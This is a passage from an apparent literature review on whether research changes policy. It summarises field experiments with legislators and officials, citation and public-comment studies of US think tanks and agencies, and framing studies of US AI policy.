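Researchers have tried similar emails on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Its headline is consistent with Schiff and Schiff's finding about stories, but the recipients were "legislative champions", chosen because they already worked on the subject or spoke about it. In another experiment, on childhood trauma, adding local economic data to state statistics raised legislators' viewing rate for the first email by 42.6%. However, *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but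 only Democrats* (2022) reports that the economic data made no difference to Republicans, who responded more to national figures. The best way to present a subject to one party may therefore have no effect on the other, although Schiff and Schiff found no such split on AI.

### Briefings and lobbying in state legislatures

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used an outcome much closer to a decision. In a state legislature that Zelizer does not name, a staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, briefed legislators one at a time on pending bills. The staffer explained the problem, the cost and the proposed change in the law, and said that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. The study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills. Zelizer randomly chose four bills to brief each legislator on, which produced 304 legislator-bill pairs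 with a briefing and 912 without.

Legislators cosponsored (publicly signed on to) a bill in 13.5% of the pairs with a briefing and 8.1% of the pairs without, a relative rise of about two-thirds. At the lower rate, about 25 signatures would have followed the 304 briefings. There were 41, so the briefings produced roughly 16 extra signatures, or about one per bill.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings covered it critically. About 19 legislators would have had a briefing on that bill, since each briefing covered a quarter of the list. They were 17 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. That difference is only about three votes, so the evidence is thin. Still, it suggests that critical research can reduce support for a proposal, and that the staffer was not simply making members feel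 good about veterans' bills. This is as relevant to groups that want less AI regulation as to groups that want more.

The conditions were favourable. Legislators had few other sources of information on veterans' issues, because none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on the subject some years earlier. Hardly anyone opposes helping veterans, and only one of the 16 bills received any "no" votes. Even so, in the journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer reports that the research convinced members who were predisposed to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to. The advocacy coalition framework predicts this result.

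A year later, in the same legislature, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, compared the caucus staffer with an outside advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who still attended the legislature's meetings. The researchers randomly assigned different legislators to each, and both gave the same information in person. The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators, so he did not lack access, but his legislators were no more likely to support the bills than those who met neither person. Legislators assigned to the staffer were over 10 percentage points more likely to support them. However, two popular bills had by chance come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings, and after adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated the effect at 4 points.

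They conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an advocate. This is plausible, but the experiment had only one staffer and one advocate, who may have differed in other ways. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer recalls personally holding the first year's briefings on behalf of the caucus, and the second year used the same staffer. The result may therefore be partly due to Zelizer, a political scientist, explaining bills better than the advocate did.

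Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a full-time legislature in the Northeast, each with about 200 members. In two successive years, a college's lobbyist emailed some members research on student aid and building grants. In the third experiment, the president of a college association emailed some members research on student aid. Both asked legislators to tweet their support, because nobody can cosponsor a single line of a budget. None of the experiments had a detectable effect, and in the association's experiment no legislator in either group tweeted. Over the two years of the lobbyist's campaign, members supported the programmes 2.4% of the time if they never received the research, 3.2% if they received it in one year, and 1.2% if they received it in both.

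A legislator might support student aid without tweeting about it, and an email is easy to ignore. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists changed the positions legislators took by inviting their staff to dinner, but not by lobbying the same kind of staff in the capitol building. The timing may have mattered most. All four experiments began when the content of the proposals was largely final, and Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more effect earlier, when someone is deciding what to propose or drafting the text. AI policy groups do much of their work at that earlier stage, so an experiment on late persuasion can't show whether that work succeeds. Encode, for example, sponsored SB 53 and so was involved long before most legislators had to take a position on it.

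### Matching researchers with congressional offices

An experiment in the US Congress began before legislators had written their bills. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Its staff asked offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, found researchers with the right expertise, trained them and arranged meetings. Offices in the control group got publicly available research materials.

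In the six months after the programme began in 2019, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained research language. Crowley and colleagues found that 23% more of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced a bill with research language. The matched offices were no more likely to introduce child and family bills overall, and fewer of them introduced bills without research language. The programme therefore probably changed how offices wrote bills they would have introduced anyway.

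The effect on what those bills would do is less clear. Crowley and colleagues counted a bill if it cited a study, reported statistics or called for new research. A bill therefore counted the same whether research had determined its main provision or an office had added a citation to a finished proposal, which would be symbolic use. In a survey, staff in the matched offices valued research 7% more as a way of understanding issues. They did not value it more as a direct basis for policy or as support for positions they already held. This agrees with Carol Weiss's view that research mostly influences how officials think.

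Research language might still help a bill pass. *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* (Buttikofer, 2026) describes a study of 27,703 state bills on child abuse and neglect. The bills that became law were 25 to 27% more likely to contain research language. But the language wasn't randomly assigned, and experienced sponsors with good staff may both cite more research and pass more bills. This correlation therefore can't be added to the result from Congress to show that matching researchers with offices leads to more laws.

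### Policies that officials could adopt themselves

The best evidence that research can change a policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In the larger one, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a conference of the national confederation of municipalities and invited them to a 45-minute session. A presenter explained what several trials had found about the simple policy of sending taxpayers a reminder letter. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminders.

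In the control group, 32% of municipalities used the letters. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, because only 37.9% of those invited came and they may have been the keenest. That comparison implies a difference of around 4 points, which they scaled up to allow for the mayors who stayed away. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect of attending could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 20 points. However, tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, and officials in the invited municipalities still had more accurate beliefs about what the letters achieve.

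In the other experiment, 764 officials could give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then revised their estimates in the direction of the findings and gave more weight to studies with larger samples, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed what they already believed. The coalition framework would predict such a bias on a divisive subject, but early childhood programmes may not have been divisive enough to produce it.

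Hjort and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive. A trusted association hosted the session, and the researchers warn that mayors might respond differently to research from a local think tank. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

Officials often fail to adopt a policy even when the evidence comes from their own city. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test changes to letters, emails and similar messages. The cities had agreed to each change, helped design it and tried it on their own residents, but they kept using it in only 27% of cases.

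The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had appeared to make things worse. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had, but in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) when the trial had introduced a new message. Academics and practitioners surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points rather than 55.

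DellaVigna and colleagues favour organisational inertia as the explanation. A city that already posts a letter about unpaid fines has staff, a schedule and a budget for it, and only needs to change the wording. A city without such a letter has to create all of this, and most of these cities sent nothing once the trial ended. The same gap appeared between departments of a single city and for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so neither a city's general competence nor the cost of postage explains it well. When the researchers asked city employees what would help, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

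This study was a follow-up, not an experiment on adoption, because nobody randomly assigned which cities already had a letter. It also doesn't show that evidence was irrelevant. Cities adopted 38% of the changes in the third of trials with the largest effects and 17% in the third with the smallest. With only 73 trials, this difference is not statistically significant, but it is too big to dismiss.

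Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned senior civil servants in Pakistan to workshops on AI. The training made them more willing to adopt AI and increased the money they allocated to digitisation. Some were also randomly assigned material on AI fairness, which reduced both their willingness and the funding. A workshop is a much more intensive treatment than an email, and these officials controlled budgets, so the experiment resembles the Brazilian one more than Schiff and Schiff's. The results suggest that how teaching officials about AI affects policy depends on what the course emphasises, so the people who choose the syllabus have some influence over the result.

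### A survey of local officials

In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos asked 1,713 US local government employees to choose between imaginary programmes (*What policymakers want*, 2026). Each person saw pairs of programmes in tables listing details such as cost, results, political support and the method of evaluation. The researchers varied these details at random to measure how much each one changed the chance that an official would recommend a programme.

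Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable rather than unfavourable political conditions added 8.9 points, low rather than high cost added 5.7, and a good fit with existing processes added 5.4. The quality of the study hardly mattered. A randomised experiment added only 2.2 points compared with a focus group, a difference that could easily be chance, and raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Officials also tended to assume that studies with large effects were more reliable.

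Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave that effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. A research group that wants to impress officials therefore has an incentive to describe a rise from 3% to 4% as a rise of a third. Researchers who study influence have the same incentive when they describe their own results.

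The officials were recommending imaginary programmes and didn't have to find anyone to run them, which may explain why effect size influenced their choices most in the survey but predicted so little in the cities that DellaVigna and colleagues followed. Their weak response to sample size also seems to conflict with the Brazilian results, but Hjort and colleagues described each study by only its location and sample size, while Spohn and colleagues gave officials up to 15 details at once. Officials may notice sample size more when they have fewer other details to consider. Only 0.7% of the people whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and 2.5% of the participants held elected office, so the survey is a poor guide to legislators.

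Spohn and colleagues also used an AI model to classify 15,995 research documents by the information they contained. About 88% described the evaluation method, but only about 30% reported what the programme cost and fewer than 12% discussed the political context. Much research leaves out information that officials use to decide whether they can act on the findings.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Who supplied the research | Outcome | Result |
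|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | AI think tank, by email | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | Up 28% with expert information, 34% with stories |
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | Up 5.4 points, from 8.1% |
| Camp and colleagues | Advocate in person; lobbyists by email | Cosponsorship; tweets of support | No detectable effect |
| Crowley and colleagues | Researchers matched to offices | Research language in bills | 23% more offices |
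| Hjort and colleagues | Session at a municipal association's conference | Use of a policy 15–24 months later | Up 10 points, from 32% |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | The city's own trial | Continued use of the tested change | 67% with an existing message, 12% without |

Effects didn't consistently shrink as the outcome got closer to a real decision, because the people in these studies had different amounts of power. A Brazilian mayor who believes in reminder letters can have them sent, while a state legislator who believes in a bill can add one signature, and a committee, either chamber or the governor may still stop it. The 10 points in Brazil therefore represent changes in policy, while Zelizer's 5 points represent changes in individual legislators' positions. Most of the bills in Zelizer's study never reached a vote in the chamber. If the same pattern holds for AI, research should change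 an agency's guidance or a purchasing rule more easily than a statute.

The money and organisation that a change requires also matter. A reminder letter needs little money and no new organisation, but DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities usually dropped even a letter if they had no routine for sending it. This suggests that, other things being equal, a group that wants AI developers to report incidents is more likely to succeed by proposing an extra question on a form that companies already file than by proposing a new agency. A new agency might still be worth far more, so a better chance of success is not enough reason to prefer the smaller proposal.

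Most independent research groups are in a worse position than the messengers who succeeded. The caucus staffer worked inside the legislature, and the Brazilian presenter had the backing of the mayors' association. The advocate and the lobbyists were outsiders with a known interest, and their research had no measurable effect. A think tank with no client in the legislature falls between these groups, and no experiment has compared one with a staffer who had the same information. If Camp and colleagues are right about trust, a group may achieve more by informing committee or caucus staff, who then brief members, than by approaching members directly. Its influence would then be harder to trace, because members would credit the staff.

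Some of the veterans' bills had powerful opponents. Lobbyists and interest groups objected to the one with the drafting error, and the following year business groups opposed a bill that encouraged employers to give veterans paid time off on Veterans Day. But nobody designed these experiments to measure how opposition changes the influence of research. Veterans' benefits, student aid and tax reminders do not threaten a large industry, whereas a law on frontier models imposes duties on some of the richest companies in the world, which can send their own experts to answer any report. These experiments cannot show whether legislators would then be more likely to discount both sides or to value an independent source more because everyone else has a stake.

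Even where research worked, most of the apparent successes would have happened without it. In Zelizer's experiment, about 25 of the 41 signatures that followed a briefing, or three in five, would probably have come anyway. In Brazil, 32% of control municipalities used reminders, and the session raised use by 10 points among those whose mayors attended, so about three-quarters of the attending mayors who used reminders would have done so without it. These figures give a rough starting point for process tracing. When officials follow a group's recommendation on a cheap or popular measure after a single briefing from a trusted source, the chance that the briefing made the difference is perhaps 25 to 40%. The chance should be lower for an outsider's email about a contested bill, and nobody has measured it for a group that spent two years helping to write a bill.

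## What citations and public comments show

The field experiments followed at most several thousand people, usually for a year or two, while public records cover far more. Governments publish millions of documents, many with references, and US agencies publish both the comments they receive on a draft rule and the final rule. Researchers can count whose work officials cite and compare what outsiders asked for with what they got. But citations and comments aren't assigned at random, so the counts measure only uptake.

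### Whom government documents cite

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million policy documents that 231 think tanks and more than 100 federal, state and city bodies published between 1998 and September 2021. The documents came from Overton, a database that also extracts their references. The paper classed a document as science-based if it cited at least one scientific publication, so even a long report with a single reference to a journal article qualified.

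The government bodies cited 81,163 documents from think tanks, other government bodies and intergovernmental organisations, and about 40% of these were science-based. Think tanks were the largest source of the science-based documents, while most of those containing no science came from other parts of government. Congress relied on think tanks even more than other federal bodies did, and close to 58% of the science-based documents it cited came from them.

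Kim and colleagues' results don't show that government gets most of its science from think tanks, because they compared only three kinds of supplier and left out universities and companies. They also did not count officials' direct citations of journal articles, and they classed the National Bureau of Economic Research as a think tank, although it mainly circulates working papers by university economists. Think tanks were the leading source in 13 of 17 policy areas, but in only 8 of 22 scientific fields.

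Kim and colleagues classified think tanks by ideology using a score based on the positions the organisations had taken on bills in Congress. They also labelled members of the State Policy Network, a conservative association, as right-leaning, and searched mission statements for ideological keywords. They classified 72 think tanks as left-leaning, 49 as right-leaning and 104 as non-ideological. They then checked whether congressional committees cited different think tanks when control of the chamber changed.

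A House committee document had about 50% higher odds of citing a left-leaning think tank under Democratic control than under Republican control, and about 20% lower odds of citing a right-leaning one. In the Senate, the odds of citing a left-leaning think tank were almost 40% higher under Democratic control, but citations of right-leaning ones did not clearly change. These relative differences are large, but the citations are rare. The size of the errors in the House model suggests that only about 3% of documents cite a left-leaning think tank, and 50% higher odds would raise a rate of 3% to about 4.5%.

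This result fits the advocacy coalition framework, which predicts that analysis mostly gives allies arguments to use. But the people citing the think tanks may not be legislators. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) explain in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* that the records of committee meetings consist mainly of hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. A think tank scholar who mentions a colleague's report in testimony therefore creates a congressional citation. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses, so a change in party control would change the citations even if no legislator had read any of the reports.

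### Citations between think tanks

Kim and colleagues also examined 51,704 citations between think tank documents. Left-leaning think tanks cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. There were 72 left-leaning organisations and 49 right-leaning ones, which explains only some of this difference. Citations became more segregated over the two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cited their own side. Right-leaning think tanks cited the left more often over time, though such citations remained rare.

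When two linked documents both cited science, they were less likely to come from the same ideological camp. This pattern was strongest when the science was among the most cited in its field, and it also appeared when Kim and colleagues compared citations made by a single think tank. It arose because both left and right turned to non-ideological organisations such as RAND, a large research institute, not because they cited each other more. These organisations may give opponents a common source of facts, which is close to the role of a professional forum in the coalition framework. Kim and colleagues can't tell whether science reduces division or whether less divisive subjects attract more science.

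One study measured a think tank's influence by its centrality in a network of citations between think tanks. It used both the number of citations each think tank received and a score that gives more weight to citations from organisations that are themselves much cited. Think tanks that used more science were more central, whatever their ideology, and this held after allowing for age, revenue, location and output. But centrality measures influence over other think tanks, so a group could rank near the top without affecting any law, and one that briefs committee staff in private could rank near the bottom.

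### Different parties cite different studies

Furnas and colleagues studied citations of scientific papers in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from ideological think tanks. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science under Democratic control as under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited on average 196 more scientific papers in the following two-year Congress, with no similar rise before the switch. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

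The two sides also cited mostly different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference. Most papers were cited only once, so both sides couldn't have cited them, but the gap persisted among papers cited at least twice. In Congress, both parties cited 31% of those papers, while 59% would be expected by chance.

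Furnas and colleagues give the example of two reports on the minimum wage. The left-of-centre Urban Institute cited research on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely on employment. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, one appeared in both reports. Each list could be accurate, because the institutes had framed the issue differently, but a legislator who read only one report would have missed the other side's main argument.

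Trust may also matter. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in and around US government, 96% of Democrats but only 64% of Republicans said they trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Another possible reason, according to Furnas and colleagues, is that most American scientists are Democrats and may study subjects that Democratic politicians care about.

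A later paper, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), compared scientific fields. Both parties cited the same economics and energy papers at roughly half the rate expected by chance, and the same computer science papers at only 20 to 25% of the chance rate. Most AI bills came after these data end, so the computer science figure may not hold for AI. But the papers that both parties cited also tended to be older and were less often preprints (drafts released before peer review). AI research circulates largely as preprints, and officials often want it within months. A group with a new finding about AI models may therefore struggle to win citations from both parties, even if the finding is sound.

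### How agencies make rules

Agencies write most of the detailed rules that put US laws into practice. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a draft rule with its reasoning and evidence, gives anyone a set period to send written comments, considers them, and then issues a legally binding final rule. Courts can review whether the agency ignored the comments, but it doesn't have to change the rule in response to them. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes this as a right to participate without a right to influence.

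The notice-and-comment procedure suits independent research groups because anyone can comment without an invitation, the agency must consider the argument, and a researcher can later compare the draft, the comment and the final text. However, Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) lists military and foreign affairs, grants, contracts and general statements of policy among the exempt decisions. Much federal AI policy takes the form of plans, guidance and voluntary frameworks. Agencies may ask for comments on these but usually don't have to.

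A final rule can also differ from its draft for many reasons. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules from most agencies before they publish the draft and again before they publish the final rule. Yackee reports research in which this office suggested changes to about three-quarters of the drafts it reviewed. When rules attracted lobbying at the final review, their content changed by an average of 18% during that review. If a think tank's proposal appears in the final rule, an investigator has to rule out a White House request as the cause.

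### Whose comments match the final rule

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments between 1994 and 2001 and found that only business comments influenced the content of the final rules. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign that business had more influence than other commenters.

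One explanation is that businesses are often the only ones to send detailed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, while groups representing the people the rules would protect sent only a few general comments. If this explanation is right, an independent group with technical staff could have an unusually large effect just by taking part. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies respond most to coalitions of varied organisations, which a small group can join.

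A group can appear to have persuaded an agency when it only chose its allies well. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions were more successful when they mobilised more members of Congress, but that members disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions. Groups may also start campaigns when they already expect to win.

More recent work uses AI models to read comments in bulk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* summarises a study in which Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker examined more than 65,000 letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The letters concerned 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024 and contained about 395,000 answers to the SEC's questions. The researchers compared each answer with the draft rule and with what the SEC eventually did.

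Firms agreed with the SEC's draft 64% of the time and small investors 39%. On the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with the draft, but only 1.2 points more likely to agree with provisions that the SEC adopted. The comment letters can't have caused the agreement with the draft, because people wrote them after it appeared. Firms may have influenced the SEC earlier, and those that met SEC officials were about 7 points more likely to agree with its drafts. But the SEC may also have shared the firms' views from the start. Small investors' views matched the outcome most often when the SEC dropped a provision, which suggests that it is easier to stop a proposal through comments than to rewrite it.

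### How often agencies change the text

Estimates of how often agencies respond to comments depend heavily on what researchers count as a response. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. More than half of requests to clarify wording led to a change, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often.

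*DOCKET* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 cases, each with a comment, a draft provision (if there was one) and the final provision. The final rule adopted specific phrasing from the comment in 13.8% of cases and met the commenter's concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8%. In the rest, the comment only addressed the same topic or the agency rejected it. Provisions that the agency added after the draft contained a commenter's phrasing more often (26%) than those it modified (11%). The sample included only provisions that changed, so an average comment on an average rule must influence the final text less often.

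When the agency seemed to respond to a comment, it used the commenter's wording slightly less than half the time, so searching only for matching clauses would miss many responses. Even a match can mislead, because several commenters may have proposed the same phrase, and *DOCKET* doesn't establish which of them the agency was following.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, divided draft EPA rules into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and about 52% of the others. Within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been chance, so the overall gap may reflect contested rules changing more throughout rather than commenters' influence. The EPA was also about as likely to revise an obligation that commenters supported as one they opposed.

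The EPA revised more than 6,000 obligations, but commenters in Fan and Yao's sample addressed only 684 in total, so at least 89% of the revised obligations had drawn no comment in the sample. This figure probably overstates how little the comments mattered, because more than half of all comments to the EPA arrived only as attached files, which many organisations use, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just a sample of these.

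They also tested whether software can recognise an important change. A program that compared wording classified 58 of 116 revisions as editorial. People who read the same revisions and asked whether a company would have to behave differently classified only 15 that way. Replacing "30 days" with "90 days", for example, barely alters a sentence but triples the time a company has to comply. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, counted far more change than Fan and Yao, who found that nearly half survived unaltered. Leahey's method relies on sentence structure, so it can count a reworded duty as a different one.

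### Citing experts without following them

An agency may cite a comment to prepare for a lawsuit. A court may ask whether the agency considered the evidence, so the agency has a reason to cite serious comments even when it rejects them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reports a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the rule's binding text, and agencies often cited well-resourced groups whose requests they had rejected.

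The SEC study found the same problem with experts, a category that included academics, lawyers and auditors. The SEC cited them far more often than their agreement with the final rules would suggest. Downing and colleagues think that it used expert letters to explain its decisions even when it had not adopted the experts' positions. This symbolic use of research matters for any group that reports citations to its donors, because a citation in a final rule shows only that the agency knew of the group's work. Checking whether the agency followed it requires finding the request in the group's comment and comparing the proposed rule with the final one.

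Groups can also influence policy without being cited. An official may change a draft after a meeting, or hire a researcher who already holds the view a think tank has argued for. These routes are hard to study from public records, but companies meet officials more than most other participants do. In the SEC data, 15% of the responses from firms came from those that had met officials. For small investors, the share was about 1%.

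### Consultations on AI

Kim and colleagues' data end in September 2021, before ChatGPT and most state and federal AI bills. Researchers studying AI policy have mainly examined submissions to the government. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* covers 2,664 substantial comments in 40 federal proceedings. At equal length, comments from civil society groups and universities contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

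This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, though they may supply such evidence elsewhere. It doesn't show that the better-documented comments had more effect, because many of the proceedings have not led to regulation, which left the researchers no outcome to compare the comments with.

More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them produced 55% of all such self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, nine were universities and ten were businesses. An agency that counted references would overestimate how much independent support these groups had for their claims.

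Two studies compare AI consultations with the documents that followed. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the main topics in letters about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan mostly covered topics that concerned the private sector, such as security and AI development, and gave less space to individuals' worries about how AI would affect their lives. But President Trump's order calling for the plan had made American dominance in AI the goal before anyone could comment. Companies may have persuaded the administration or may have already agreed with it, and shared topics don't show which. They also don't show whether the companies and the administration agreed on what to do about a topic.

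In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) studied a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president. The agency asked 52 questions about AI models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, are widely available. About 300 people and organisations replied, most of them with a direct stake in the subject. Aaronson's main complaint is that NTIA did not respond to the comments or include details of them in its final report.

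Even if Aaronson is right, the comments may have mattered. Most commenters seemed to favour open models but worry about their risks, and in July 2024 NTIA recommended monitoring the risks without immediately restricting the models. The recommendation could reflect the comments or NTIA's own judgment. Telling these apart would require more specific evidence, such as an early draft that recommended restrictions or a monitoring proposal that only one commenter had made.

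### How often policy changes at all

Studies of public comments start with rules that an agency has already decided to propose, so they miss most of what groups want from government. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 98 issues from the reports that Washington lobbyists must file. They interviewed people on each side and followed the issues for four years, whether or not anything happened.

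Policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues by the end. When it did change, the change was usually substantial, which fits punctuated equilibrium theory. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, partly because wealthy and poor organisations often worked on the same side. Support from senior government officials predicted who won much better than lobbying spending did.

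The weak effect of money is only partly reassuring, because companies that already have the policy they want can win by preventing change, and past spending may have helped to produce that policy. Lobbyists also report only issues that somebody is lobbying on, so the sample leaves out ideas that nobody thought worth the expense.

On these figures, a group that wants a new AI law should expect no change over several years, and if the law did change, the group's work might not be the reason. The same figures make it harder to show that a group opposing a law helped stop it. If policy stays the same on 60% of issues, a group that always opposed change would get the outcome it wanted most of the time, even if it published nothing.

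## Studies of frames and coalitions in AI policy

Citation and comment counts show whose work reached officials, but not how officials understood the issue or which organisations were working together. Political scientists have studied both questions for AI by coding government documents, surveying legislators and comparing what organisations say they want. Nearly all their data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the studies are useful for testing predictions about young policy fields but are a poor guide to the politics of 2026.

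### Ethics in federal AI documents

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government lists as its key AI strategy papers. They totalled about 2,300 pages, and most came from executive agencies. Schiff labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions, focusing events and issue frames it contained. The three frames were innovation (growth and productivity), geopolitics (competition with other countries) and ethics (social and ethical risks).

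Ethics appeared in 57 of the documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 and ethics in only 12. Agencies tended to raise ethics in introductions and mission statements, but their proposals tended to be about other things. Four kinds of solution made up 53% of all those mentioned: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training workers. Even when agencies discussed trust or transparency, they often presented these as ways to get more people to use AI.

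Scandals had little visible effect on the documents. Only 10 mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although by 2020 the press had reported biased hiring software, wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. Forty mentioned other events, such as a technical advance or a move by a rival country. This agrees with Birkland's finding that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows. The same scandals may still have influenced legislators, whom Schiff did not study here.

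Schiff draws largely on Kingdon to explain the gap between ethical statements and proposals. Some ethical proposals, such as redistributing wealth, went beyond what US policymakers would accept. Others seemed technically unready. In a 2019 document on AI standards, the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, reported broad agreement that ethics should count, but doubted there was enough scientific basis for writing it into standards. Agencies also kept to familiar work. The road safety agency, for example, could address the safety of self-driving cars but had no obvious way to reduce inequality.

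The study therefore supports the prediction that attention achieves little without a workable proposal. This support is limited because Schiff inferred which proposals were feasible from the same documents that left them out. One person also did all the coding, and someone else might have drawn the categories differently. The results are some evidence against the prediction that groups gain influence by redefining an issue, since officials adopted the language of ethics without changing most of their proposals. A defender of that theory could reply that ethics never replaced innovation as the main frame, so the issue's image had not changed.

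### Who led Congress's attention to AI

The finding Signé reports, that public attention influenced Congress on the economics of AI but not its ethics, comes from Schiff (2024), *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*. Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used software to identify the frames from keywords, then tested whether weeks with unusually many messages from one group also had more from another.

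When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical weekly swing, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI, a 22% increase on their average of 6.7 a week. The increase was 20% for the innovation frame, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, though the last two could have been due to chance. Tweets from Congress had hardly any effect on the public's tweets.

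The ethics result doesn't rule out public influence. The *New York Times* also had an estimated effect of 13% on Congress's overall attention to AI, and that estimate was statistically significant because it was more precise than the ethics estimate. Congress and the public may also have been reacting to the same news, although an analysis of the effects of earlier weeks gave a similar pattern.

Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to about 8%. People who tweet about AI therefore probably did not cause most of the change in Congress. Researchers and campaigners may have, but Schiff did not measure their influence. The press is another possible cause, because ethics already appeared in about 70% of the newspaper's AI articles at the start and over 90% by the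 end.

### How much evidence to demand before acting

AI researchers now disagree about how much evidence officials should have before they act, a question raised by NIST's doubts about ethics standards. Bommasani and colleagues, in their 2025 Carnegie article, argue that policy should follow scientific evidence and also help to produce it, for example by encouraging tests before a model's release, requiring disclosure and protecting outside researchers who examine models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks. They add that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

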